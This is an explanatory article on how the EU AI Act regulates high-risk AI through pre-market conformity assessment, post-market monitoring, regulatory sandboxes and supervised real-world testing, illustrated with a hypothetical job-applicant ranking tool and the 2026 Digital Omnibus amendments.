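# Regulating AI by pre-market conformity assessment or by testing in real conditions of use

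## What is the choice between assessing AI before sale and testing it in use?

Conformity assessment is a procedure for showing that a product, process or system meets specified requirements. The European Union (EU) requires it before toys, machinery, medical devices and many other goods can be sold, and either the manufacturer or an independent body carries it out. Testing in real conditions of use means measuring how well a product does a given job where people use it. A regulator can ask for either kind of evidence, or both, before trusting an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much weight to give each. The main legal example is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and allows for both kinds of evidence.

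A child's car seat shows what checks before sale and checks in use can each do. Before the seat goes on sale, a laboratory can strap a dummy into it, stop it abruptly on a test sled and measure the forces on the dummy's head and chest. Engineers can repeat the test exactly, and no child rides in a seat that fails. But the sled test cannot show how many parents thread the harness wrongly, or how the seat sits on the sloping bench of an older car. Inspections in car parks and records of real crashes can show both, though only after families have used the seat for some time. Lawyers call rules that apply before a product reaches the market ex ante, and rules that apply afterwards ex post.

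### A tool that ranks job applicants

In a hypothetical case, a software company uses ten years of hiring records from banks and insurers to train a tool that ranks job applicants, then sells it to employers. A recruiter uploads two hundred applications and gets back a list with the most promising candidates at the top. The customers include a supermarket chain filling posts at its head office and a hospital hiring administrators.

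Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain and the hospital are deployers, organisations that use the system under their own authority. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. If the company's instructions say the tool is for "ranking applicants for office jobs" and the hospital starts ranking nurses with it, the hospital is using it outside its intended purpose, and the company's evidence does not cover that use.

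The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the first draft of the AI Act, classifies a system as high-risk according to its intended purpose. A high-risk system serves a listed sensitive use or is a safety-relevant part of certain regulated products. Measuring performance in use also depends on the intended purpose, because Article 3 defines performance as a system's ability to achieve that purpose, and without a stated purpose nobody could tell a good result from a bad one.

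Even when a system is used for its intended purpose, it can perform poorly if the data it processes in use differ from the data on which it was built or tested. This difference is called distribution shift. For example, people who apply for administrative jobs at a hospital may have had more part-time work and more career breaks than people who applied to banks. The usual way to look for the effects of distribution shift is external validation, which measures the system's performance on people or sites that played no part in its development. The company could run the tool on last year's applications from a hospital that supplied no training records. No applicant's job would depend on the result, so external validation can take place well before anyone relies on the tool.

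Conformity assessment of the ranking tool would start from the legal requirements. The European Commission grouped these in 2021 under data and data governance, documentation and record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness, accuracy and security. The company would have to show, for instance, where the hiring records came from, whether they include enough women and older applicants, how accurate the rankings are and how a recruiter can overrule them. The company carries out the check itself for this kind of tool, under a procedure called internal control.

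Testing in use would start with how recruiters use the rankings. A researcher might give the rankings to half the hospital's departments for six months, then compare how many qualified applicants of each sex and age group reached an interview in each half. The researcher would also check whether recruiters ever read past the first ten names, because their formal power to overrule the list makes little difference if nobody uses it. The test still would not show how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

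### Timing, object and place

These two programmes differ in several ways, and people who argue for one programme are often defending only one of those differences. The evidence may come before or after the system is marketed. Examiners may review documents and processes, or they may measure performance. They may take those measurements in a laboratory or across the varied settings where people use the system.

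An objection under one of these headings may not apply to the others. If the objection is that documents prove little, a measured result obtained before sale could answer it. If the objection is that the test site was unlike a hospital, a trial in a hospital could answer it, also before sale. Only the objection that some failures take thousands of users and several years to appear is about timing. Five checks on the ranking tool show how the answers combine.

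| Check on the ranking tool | Timing | Object | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company reviews its technical documents and quality procedures | Before sale | Documents and processes | Company offices |
| The company measures accuracy on applications it held back from training | Before sale | Measured performance | Laboratory |
| The company tries the tool on consenting applicants at one hospital | Before sale | Measured performance | Place of use |
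| An authority calls for the documents of a tool already on the market | After sale | Documents and processes | Authority's offices |
| The company tracks results across all its customers | After sale | Measured performance | Many places of use |

All three checks before sale can contribute to a conformity assessment. The laboratory test and, more surprisingly, the hospital trial may well be part of the assessment rather than alternatives to it. Article 3 defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", to gather data and verify that the system meets the Act's requirements. Such a trial does not count as putting the system on the market if the company meets the legal conditions.

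Real-world testing in the Act's sense is thus a supervised trial before marketing. It supplies evidence for the pre-market assessment, although people tend to treat the two as alternatives. The Act also treats it more strictly than other development work. According to the text archived by the research group ETO, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before marketing from the Act, but not testing in real-world conditions. Tracking the tool across paying customers is called post-market monitoring, in which the provider continually collects and analyses data on how a marketed system performs.

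### What would make one approach better

One way to compare the two approaches is by the quality of the safety evidence they produce. Good evidence concerns the version of the system that people use, covers the people it affects, includes enough cases to reveal uncommon failures, and does not rely entirely on the seller's word. Neither approach guarantees all of this. A careful independent laboratory may still test the wrong population, and a provider with data from every customer may not want to publish them.

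Assessors may also be unable to know enough before sale to estimate risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so assessors need to estimate both. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainties, where the probability and impact of bad outcomes are incalculable. If that is right, a risk estimate made before sale may be a guess. Testing in use can replace some of those guesses with measured rates, but only for harms that are frequent and visible enough to count, and some harms are easy to miss, such as a qualified applicant being moved down to 140th place.

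The other standard is the effect on the improvement of the technology, and early arguments about this conflict. Chivot (2020), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the White Paper* that the Commission's plans would slow AI innovation and adoption in the EU. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argued in *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that trustworthy technology helps European industry compete in the long term, because accidents and misuse could destroy the trust it needs. Both submissions concern competitiveness or adoption at least as much as improvement, but a company can sell more copies of a ranking tool without the tool getting any better at ranking.

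### The dispute since 2020

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed an "objective, prior conformity assessment" for high-risk applications. A legal briefing on Mondaq described this as a familiar part of EU product law, which for AI could extend to the algorithms and the training data. The Commission conceded that some requirements, such as the duty to inform users, are hard to verify in advance, and that systems that keep learning might need repeated assessment. Its original plan therefore combined assessment before sale with continued monitoring by national authorities afterwards.

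Within months, critics objected that AI was poorly suited to this approach. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave an early and detailed version of the objection in its *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper* (2020). ITIF doubted that the legal system and testing infrastructure built for physical goods such as toys would work for AI. It pointed to the EU's recent rules for medical devices, where both standards and testing capacity had fallen short. It also accused the Commission of applying the precautionary principle, the idea that innovators must prove a technology safe before deploying it, and of underestimating how well market forces could stop flawed systems from spreading.

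That last argument is weak for the ranking tool, because the customer is the employer. Rejected applicants usually do not know why they were rejected and cannot take their business elsewhere. Market forces would help only if someone measured the tool's mistakes and told employers about them. Much of the rest of ITIF's case concerns trade. For example, ITIF objected that notified bodies, the independent organisations that states designate to carry out any required outside assessments, must be located in an EU country. That may be a fair complaint, but it would hold even if the assessments were perfect, so it has little bearing on what they can establish.

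Chivot called the proposed controls onerous and counterproductive. The Center for Data Innovation's submission, which Ambur (2020) quoted on a mailing list about web standards, instead proposed encouraging continued development and testing under voluntary industry practice, with new rules only in high-risk situations with clear evidence of consumer harm. This approach relies heavily on evidence from use but does not require anyone to collect it.

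On the other side, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, urged the Commission not to weaken its plan. They thought self-assessment could never ensure trustworthy AI and wanted independent testing centres to examine high-risk systems before sale. They drew their main comparison with civil engineering, arguing that if builders must meet stringent requirements before they put up a bridge, it makes no sense to let the self-driving car that crosses it meet weaker ones. The comparison supports having requirements, but it gives less support to the idea that an assessor can verify them in advance. An engineer can calculate the load on a beam from well-understood physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how a trained model will rank a hospital's applicants. Belfield and colleagues allowed for this by also asking for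 surveillance after sale, especially of software updates and of systems that keep learning.

The European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) drew 1,215 contributions. Of the respondents who answered the question on enforcement, 62% supported combining checks before and after sale, while 3% supported checks after sale alone. Another option, external assessment before sale, was selected by 28%, and 21% selected self-assessment before sale. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have chosen more than one answer. Respondents chose to take part, so the results can't be taken to represent the public, but they suggest that the disagreement was already about how to balance the two approaches and who should do the checking.

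In April 2021, the European Commission proposed self-assessment for most of the listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, backed by strong enforcement after sale. AI that forms a safety component of a regulated product would go through the outside assessment that already existed for that product. The Commission explained the lighter treatment of the listed uses partly by a shortage of expertise, since people were only beginning to learn how to audit AI. The proposal therefore relied on evidence from after sale partly because methods for checking AI beforehand were immature. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) found in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* that the draft still had to translate vague concepts into verifiable criteria, and that assessments based on internal checks needed stronger institutional safeguards.

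Five years later, in July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, which the law firm COBALT says include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The preamble attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. ITIF had warned of much the same thing in 2020, and on this point it was right. But the delay was a failure of preparation and does not settle whether the assessments will catch bad systems once they begin.

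The same regulation extended real-world testing before sale to AI in regulated products. The debate today is mostly about whether approval should come first, with monitoring as a supplement, or whether most of the learning about a system should happen in use, as the computer scientist Ion Stoica argues in his case for continuous evaluation.

The postponement means that if the company lawfully sells its first copy of the ranking tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design in the European Union afterwards without any conformity assessment under the Act. If the company changes the design significantly, all the Act's duties apply, even if the change makes the rankings fairer.

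## How does conformity assessment of an AI system work?

From 2 December 2027, a company must show that a new applicant-ranking tool meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems before selling it in the EU. The company has to classify the tool, gather evidence on seven requirements, check that evidence by a set procedure, sign a declaration and enter the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the tool's performance. For a hiring tool, the company does all of this itself, and no outsider has to see the evidence before recruiters start using the tool.

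The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for listed uses by sixteen months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by twelve, to 2 August 2028. Commentators date the law to different months because it passed through several steps. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) dates it to the European Parliament's vote in June. According to the Official Journal, where the European Union publishes its laws, Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, the Council of national ministers agreed on 29 June, the presidents of both institutions signed on 8 July, and the law took effect on 27 July, three days after publication.

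Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That is fair for hiring tools, whose procedure stayed the same, but less so for regulated products, where the Omnibus changed what assessors must examine.

### Is the system high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists these uses under eight headings, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example under employment, so the ranking tool is on the list.

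A provider can still avoid the high-risk label if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or does not materially influence a decision. The software company would find it hard to argue that its ranking has no material influence, even though a recruiter makes the final choice, because the ranking determines which applications the recruiter reads first. The exception would more plausibly cover a program that only converts CVs to a common layout. The provider needs no prior approval, but it must record its reasons and register the system, and an authority can ask to see the reasons later.

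AI in regulated products follows a different rule. It is high-risk if it is itself the product or a safety component of it, and if the EU law on that product requires an outside assessment. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but software that only shortens waiting times would not.

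### Seven requirements and the file that documents them

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out what a high-risk system must achieve. The table follows the amended text in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke. For the ranking tool, the company's own staff produce and check every item.

| Article | Requirement | Evidence for the ranking tool |
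|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system before sale | A list of risks, such as low rankings for people with career breaks, with test results and remedies |
| 10. Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and look for bias | The origin and make-up of the hiring records, with known gaps |
| 11. Technical documentation | Complete a file before sale and keep it up to date | The file itself, which brings the other evidence together |
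| 12. Record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | A working log of the tool's operation |
| 13. Information for deployers | State the purpose, accuracy and known limits | The instructions that recruiters receive |
| 14. Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Screen designs, an override button, warnings about over-reliance |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it | Accuracy figures and the results of security tests |

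These articles contain no figures for acceptable performance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 allows the provider to sell the system only if the remaining risk is acceptable. For the ranking tool, the company decides what is appropriate and acceptable. It might require the tool to place in its top twenty at least 80% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would shortlist. The Act gives no basis for choosing 80% rather than 60%. However, the company has to choose its measure and threshold before it runs the test, so it can't try several measures and report the one with the best result. It must also state the accuracy in the instructions, so the hospital can compare it with its own experience.

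Compiling the file can expose a problem even if nobody outside the company reads it. Article 10 requires data that take account of the setting in which customers will use the system. To sell the tool to hospitals, the company has to record that all its training data came from banks and insurers, and explain how it dealt with the mismatch. A conscientious company may discover at this point that it needs more data. If the company is careless and leaves this information out, an inspector could spot the omission.

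Bias is hard to check because the company can't tell whether the tool ranks ethnic minorities lower without knowing applicants' ethnicity, and data protection law normally restricts the use of such information. In the Omnibus, the European Union added an article that allows providers and deployers to process this information to check for bias where anonymised or artificial data would not work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The hospital could therefore examine its own rankings, but the article does not oblige it to.

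The company may also lack information about parts of its own product. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's compliance and software teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for developers. Their example is a recruitment system that extracts information from CVs, converts it into numbers, scores each applicant against the job and produces a shortlist, from which a person chooses. If another firm's language model performs the first three steps, the company selling the tool is still responsible for the whole system but may know little about how the model works or what data went into it. The amended Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access the seller needs. A small software company's bargaining power will partly determine how much it can obtain from a large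 model developer.

Alongside the file, Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning the written policies and procedures by which a company designs, tests and maintains its products. The system has thirteen elements, including a schedule of tests, rules for handling data, a procedure for reporting incidents and a statement of which managers are responsible for what. A small firm can have a simpler system than a large one.

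### A framework from product law

The Act takes its procedures for checking this evidence largely from EU product law. In 2008 the EU adopted a template for such laws, Decision 768/2008, so that rules on different goods would share definitions and methods. The decision contains eight assessment modules, lettered A to H. Drafters of a law on goods such as boats or pressure equipment should choose the least burdensome modules that suit the product and its hazards.

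*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) traces which modules apply to which AI systems. Under Module A, the manufacturer checks its own product without an outside body. Under Module B, a notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then uses another module, such as C, to show that its products match that design. Under Module H, a notified body audits the manufacturer's entire quality system, and a variant, H1, adds a design examination. A single law can use several modules. The law on recreational boats, for example, assigns different procedures to different sizes of craft.

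This division between design and production makes sense for a boatyard, which can build a sound prototype and then a defective hull. It makes less sense for the ranking tool, because every copy of the software is identical. But the software changes when the company updates it, and the mix of job applicants changes too. Of the eight modules, those that audit a company's quality system come closest to examining how it would handle such changes.

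A second law from 2008 governs the outside assessors. They are private bodies, and in each country a single public authority, the national accreditation body, checks their competence and impartiality. Legal scholars have criticised the system because the provider hires the notified body. An assessor who fails too many clients may worry about losing them. Accreditation is meant to counter that pressure.

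### Internal control or a notified body

Article 43 of the AI Act sets which conformity assessment procedure applies to which AI system. AI in most regulated products goes through the procedure in that product's own law, and the assessor checks the AI requirements along with the usual ones. For some products, including cars and aircraft, the EU will instead write AI requirements into the laws that cover them. The Omnibus moved machinery into that group, and the new rules for machinery are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

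Among the listed uses, only biometrics, such as remote face recognition, may require assessment by a notified body. A provider of a biometric system can choose internal control if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications; otherwise it must use a notified body. Systems under the other seven headings, which include employment, education and law enforcement, need only internal control.

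Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an online copy of that part of the Act, lists three things for the provider to verify. For the ranking tool, company staff check the quality management system against Article 17. They then read the technical file to see whether the tool meets Articles 9 to 15, and confirm that the development process and monitoring plans match the file. Annex VI does not require these staff to be different from the people who built the tool.

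Under the Annex VII procedure, which is close to Module H1, the notified body examines much the same material and then monitors the company.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider checks it once | The notified body assesses it, then keeps it under surveillance |
| Technical file | The provider examines it | The notified body examines it |
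| Tests of the system | The provider runs them | The provider runs them, and the notified body can run its own |
| Outcome | The provider's declaration | A certificate from the notified body, then the provider's declaration |

If the ranking tool went through Annex VII, an outsider could question the 80% threshold, ask why the training data contained no hospital records, and later check whether the company was monitoring its customers' results. Under internal control, the company faces those questions only if its own staff raise them or an authority opens an investigation.

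The Commission can extend Annex VII to hiring and the other listed uses without a new act of Parliament. According to Springlex, it must consider how well internal control has protected people's health, safety and rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity would be an obstacle. In the Omnibus, the European Union drew up codes that define which kinds of AI a notified body may assess. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems have codes, so the Commission would have to add one for hiring, and assessors would need time to acquire the expertise.

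### What harmonised standards do

Requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy leave a company unsure what will satisfy an authority. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to reduce this uncertainty. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is called the presumption of conformity. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then explain how it meets the requirements by other means.

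By October 2026 there was one such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, approved it in June, and that the consumer organisation ANEC helped to write it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. As its title indicates, the standard covers the quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a wider set, whose other standards are still in development.

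The software company can follow EN 18286 to gain a presumption that its procedures are in order, but it can't yet do the same for the accuracy of its rankings or the quality of its data. This gap matters to applicants because a company can follow a good procedure and still produce a poor tool. Later standards may cover measurement in more detail, though a standard for all AI systems is unlikely to specify how accurate a hiring tool should be.

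The shortage of standards affects biometrics more sharply. A face recognition company can use internal control only if standards or specifications cover the requirements and it applies them in full. Until they exist, it must use a notified body. Some product laws similarly let manufacturers assess their own goods if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it also applies standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. The delay in writing standards therefore pushes more systems towards outside assessment, which is the opposite of what was intended. The postponement gives the standards organisations time to finish before the rule takes effect.

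### From declaration to sale

The guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* describes three steps that remain once the company has finished the assessment. The company writes a declaration of conformity for the tool, which it must keep for ten years and show to national authorities on request. It adds the CE marking, the two letters found on toys and kettles, which can be digital for software. Finally, it registers the tool in the EU database before the first sale.

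At this point other businesses may check the tool. If the software company were based in Canada, the firm importing the tool into the EU would have to verify that the assessment had taken place and that the file, marking and declaration existed. A distributor would check for the marking, the declaration and the instructions. Either must hold the tool back if it has reason to think the tool breaks the rules. These checks mostly confirm that documents exist, so an importer may well notice that the technical file is missing but is unlikely to notice that a threshold is too low.

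The declaration also establishes who is responsible. Article 16 places the duties on the provider, and Osborne Clarke's text explains when someone else becomes the provider. If the supermarket chain sold the tool to other shops under its own brand, it would become the provider and take on the duties. A substantial modification to the system can have the same effect, and it also requires a new assessment.

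### Duties after the sale

The provider must plan its monitoring before the system goes on sale, because the monitoring plan is part of the technical file. For the ranking tool, the provider might plan to collect figures from customers every three months on how many qualified men and women reached an interview, and to investigate if the gap widens. It then uses the findings to update its risk assessment under Article 9. The Act originally allowed the Commission to impose a standard form for these plans. The Omnibus replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies can now fit the plan to their product, but authorities may find it harder to compare companies' results.

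The customer holds much of the useful information. The hospital knows whom it interviewed, while the software company may have only the logs. Providers must keep logs under their control for at least six months and the technical file for ten years. An applicant who challenges a rejection after a year may therefore find full documentation of the tool's design but no record of how the tool processed the application.

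If the company has reason to believe that the tool breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool. It also has to report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of learning about them. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could qualify. Such discrimination is hard to notice when a hundred women each rank slightly too low, because the pattern only appears when somebody compares the figures.

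National market surveillance authorities can demand the file and the logs. If the same company developed both the tool and the general-purpose model inside it, the Commission's AI Office takes over supervision and can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a legal database's entry on the amended Act, lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. Rejected applicants can complain to an authority and obtain an explanation of a decision based on the tool. These rights help authorities learn of problems that the company has missed or ignored.

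### Do product procedures suit AI?

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German accreditation body but do not speak for it, argue that borrowing from product law has left gaps, starting with classification. AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the law for that product requires outside assessment, and most of those laws were drafted without AI in mind. Adding AI can make a product more dangerous than it was when legislators decided its manufacturer could be trusted to check it. EU legislators acknowledge in the AI Act's preamble that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

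Their most troubling example is custom-made diagnostic software. EU law generally requires outside assessment for higher-risk medical devices but exempts most devices made to order. Custom-made software that informs a diagnosis could therefore belong to the highest risk class, because a wrong answer might kill the patient, and still need no outside assessment. It would then not count as high-risk under the AI Act, and none of Articles 9 to 15 would apply. The medical device rules would still apply, and it is unclear how often anyone builds such software. Even so, legislators should fix a classification that misses a potentially lethal diagnostic system.

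A related problem affects toys and other goods whose manufacturers can avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. Read literally, the Act might not treat AI in these goods as high-risk, since outside assessment is not compulsory. Jacobs and colleagues favour a wider reading, because the Act contains a rule about these manufacturers that would otherwise have no purpose. The final Omnibus supports this reading by stating that the high-risk label does not remove a manufacturer's option to rely on standards, which implies that a product can have both.

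They also object to what the borrowed procedures cover. Under Modules B and C, a notified body can approve a product without auditing the company's quality system. That may be enough for a pressure valve, but they consider a single inspection inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or that its developers can't fully explain. An assessor also needs to know how the company responds when the system behaves unexpectedly, and has to return to check whether the company follows its own procedures. Bias may grow over time, for instance, if a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from.

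The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus added an assessment of the quality system but dropped the checks on the technical file. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some assessors could then approve a company's organisation without examining its AI. The final version, which the European Union signed nine days before their article appeared, keeps the checks on the file and adds both the quality assessment and the continued surveillance from Annex VII. This resolves the objection for most regulated products, at least in the text of the law.

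Conformity assessment does not work for the listed uses. If a single check is inconclusive for an opaque system in a medical device, it is hard to see why a single check by the seller is adequate for an opaque system that ranks job applicants. Readers can verify this gap in Annex VI, even if they suspect accreditation officials of favouring work for the bodies they accredit. The best defence of internal control is still the shortage of expertise that the Commission cited in 2021. Requiring assessment by a notified body could create a queue that keeps good tools off the market along with bad ones.

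Supporters can also point out that, even without an outside assessor, the Act names the provider as responsible before anyone is harmed. This matters because when a hospital's rankings go wrong, the hospital, the software company and the supplier of the language model each have a reason to blame the others. The provider must also record what it knew, what it tested and what it considered good enough. An investigator in 2030 can compare that file with what happened, which would be much harder if the provider had kept no records or could write them afterwards. Jacobs and colleagues add that the CE marking does not protect a provider from liability for a defective product, so a sensible provider has a reason to do more than the minimum.

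The bar to sale is the weakest of these advantages for a hiring tool. It can stop a company that has no file, no tests and no monitoring plan, and some companies will do better work because they have to produce all three. But the company itself decides whether the tool has passed, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Little stops a dishonest or overconfident company until an authority asks for the file, so the deterrent depends on how often authorities ask. The Commission is supposed to weigh the effectiveness of internal control before it sends more systems to notified bodies. It will have no record of how the procedure works in practice until after December 2027, and that record will be useful only if authorities open files from companies that nobody has complained about.

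## How are AI systems tested on real people under supervision?

Before its first sale, the company that makes the applicant-ranking tool can measure how the tool ranks old applications, but it can't see what recruiters do with the rankings. To find out, it needs a real employer and real applicants. Under the AI Act, the company can join a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which it develops or tests the tool under a regulator's supervision (Articles 57 to 59). It can also test the tool in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, alone or with a customer, once an authority has approved its plan (Articles 60 and 61).

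### Sandboxes and trials outside them

A company enters a sandbox by applying to a national authority. If the authority accepts, the two agree on a plan, and for a limited time the company works on its system while officials advise it on what the Act requires. The plan may include a trial on real people, but many useful projects would not need one. Article 60 covers only trials on real people, and under it the authority approves and inspects the trial rather than advising the company.

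| | Regulatory sandbox | Trial outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The authority accepts the company and agrees a plan with it | The authority approves the company's plan |
| What the company does | Develops, trains or tests the system, with or without real people | Tests the system on real people |
| Time limit | Set in the plan | Six months, extendable by six |
| Protection from fines | Yes, if the company follows the plan and official guidance in good faith | No special protection |
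| What the company has at the end | Written proof of its activities and an exit report | Its own results, which it reports to the authority |

Neither route lets a company sell a system that fails the Act's requirements. The protection from fines covers breaches of the Act during the project. It also covers breaches of other laws if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the project. The company must still compensate anyone it harms.

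Sandboxes also offer some relief from data protection law. Article 59 lets a company reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health, transport or energy. Hiring is not one of the fields, so the ranking tool would not qualify. Even in those fields, the processing may not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) calls particularly challenging. Article 59 could allow a developer to train a diagnostic system on old patient records, but it would not allow the system to influence those patients' treatment.

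### Conditions for a trial outside a sandbox

If the software company chooses Article 60 and finds a hospital willing to take part, it first writes a real-world testing plan. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the plan describes the objectives and methods, the people and places involved, the duration and the monitoring. The company sends it to the market surveillance authority of the country where the hospital is. According to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, a guide by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, if the authority does not answer within 30 days, this counts as approval unless national law requires an explicit decision. In some countries, a trial could therefore go ahead without anyone at an understaffed authority having read the plan.

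The company must also register the trial in the EU database. *Annex 9 Information to be submitted upon the registration*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the Act, lists what the entry must contain: an identification number, the provider's contact details, a description of the system, a summary of the plan, and a notice if the trial stops early. The entry has no field for results, and by default only the authorities and the Commission can read it. A company whose trial goes badly must tell the authority but does not have to tell future customers.

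Applicants must give free and informed consent before they take part. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, the company must first explain the trial's nature, aims and length, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a ranking to be disregarded. It must also tell applicants that they may refuse or leave at any time without being disadvantaged. Anyone who leaves can have their data deleted.

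Law enforcement agencies are exempt from asking for consent when asking would defeat the test, as when police test software that looks for wanted people in a crowd. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the agency must delete their personal data afterwards. These conditions are hard to enforce because people who don't know about a test can't complain about it.

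The hospital must also be able to reverse or disregard anything the tool recommends. Recruiters can easily move an applicant back up a list, but they can't offer the applicant a job that the hospital has already filled. The hospital would therefore have to delay its rejections until somebody had reviewed the low-ranked applications without relying on the tool.

The trial may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified staff from the company and the hospital must oversee the trial throughout. The authority can inspect without warning, demand changes, or suspend or end the trial. The company must report any serious incident and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the trial until it does.

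### What a trial of the ranking tool would measure

The hospital could choose half of its administrative vacancies at random and show recruiters the tool's ranking only for those. Two experienced recruiters who never see the rankings would judge which applicants were qualified. The company could then compare how many qualified applicants, including those with career breaks, reached an interview with and without the tool. If the tool ranks hospital applicants less accurately than it ranked applicants to banks, the company will have found an effect of distribution shift before any hospital buys the tool.

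A six-month trial at one hospital would give a rough answer. If 300 qualified women took part, half with the tool and half without, and about 40% of them reached an interview, chance alone could move the difference between the two groups by about 11 percentage points either way. The trial would probably detect a tool that halved women's chances of an interview, but it could easily miss one that reduced them from 40% to 35%.

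The safeguards also make the trial less like ordinary use. When some applicants for a vacancy refuse to take part, recruiters have to read their applications in the usual way alongside a ranked list of everyone else. Refusal may also be more common among people with unusual careers, who may have good reason to distrust an automated ranking and whom the company most needs to study. Because someone reviews the low-ranked applications before the rejections go out, the final hiring decisions will probably be better than they would be after the system is sold. The company should therefore record what recruiters would have done without that review.

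### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 60 originally covered only the listed uses, such as hiring. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union extended it to high-risk AI in many regulated products, including medical devices, toys and lifts. Existing rules on testing those products still apply, so a company testing a medical device under Article 60 must also follow the rules on clinical investigations.

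A new Article 60a covers products including cars, aircraft and machinery, and lets each country decide whether to allow trials. A country that allows them must adopt a framework for testing and notify the Commission before using it. These frameworks are stricter than Article 60 in one respect, because the authority and the company must agree the plan, and the authority's silence does not count as approval. They must also include the time limit, consent and oversight by qualified staff. But Article 60a does not carry over the condition that outcomes must be reversible. This leaves some of the most physically dangerous trials without a protection that job applicants have, although the condition would not suit cars well, since a collision cannot be reversed. These trials rely instead on the general duty to ensure a high level of safety, and how well that duty protects people will depend on what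 each country writes into its framework.

The Omnibus also gave countries another year to set up their sandboxes. Each country must now have at least one running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others, four months before the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools. If a country opened its sandbox on that deadline, the software company could not complete a six-month trial there before the rules took effect.

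The European Union also made several smaller changes. The Commission's AI Office may open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. When a sandbox project includes a trial on real people, the company now includes the testing plan in the sandbox plan instead of running two separate procedures. Data protection authorities must be involved in any project that uses personal data.

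### What an exit report is worth

When a company leaves a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report describing what the company did, what resulted and what both sides learned. Article 57, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up, requires market surveillance authorities and notified bodies to take the report "positively into account" and use it to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. Unlike a harmonised standard, the report does not create a presumption of conformity. A notified body that receives one for a face recognition system might decide not to repeat a test, but it must still reach its own conclusion.

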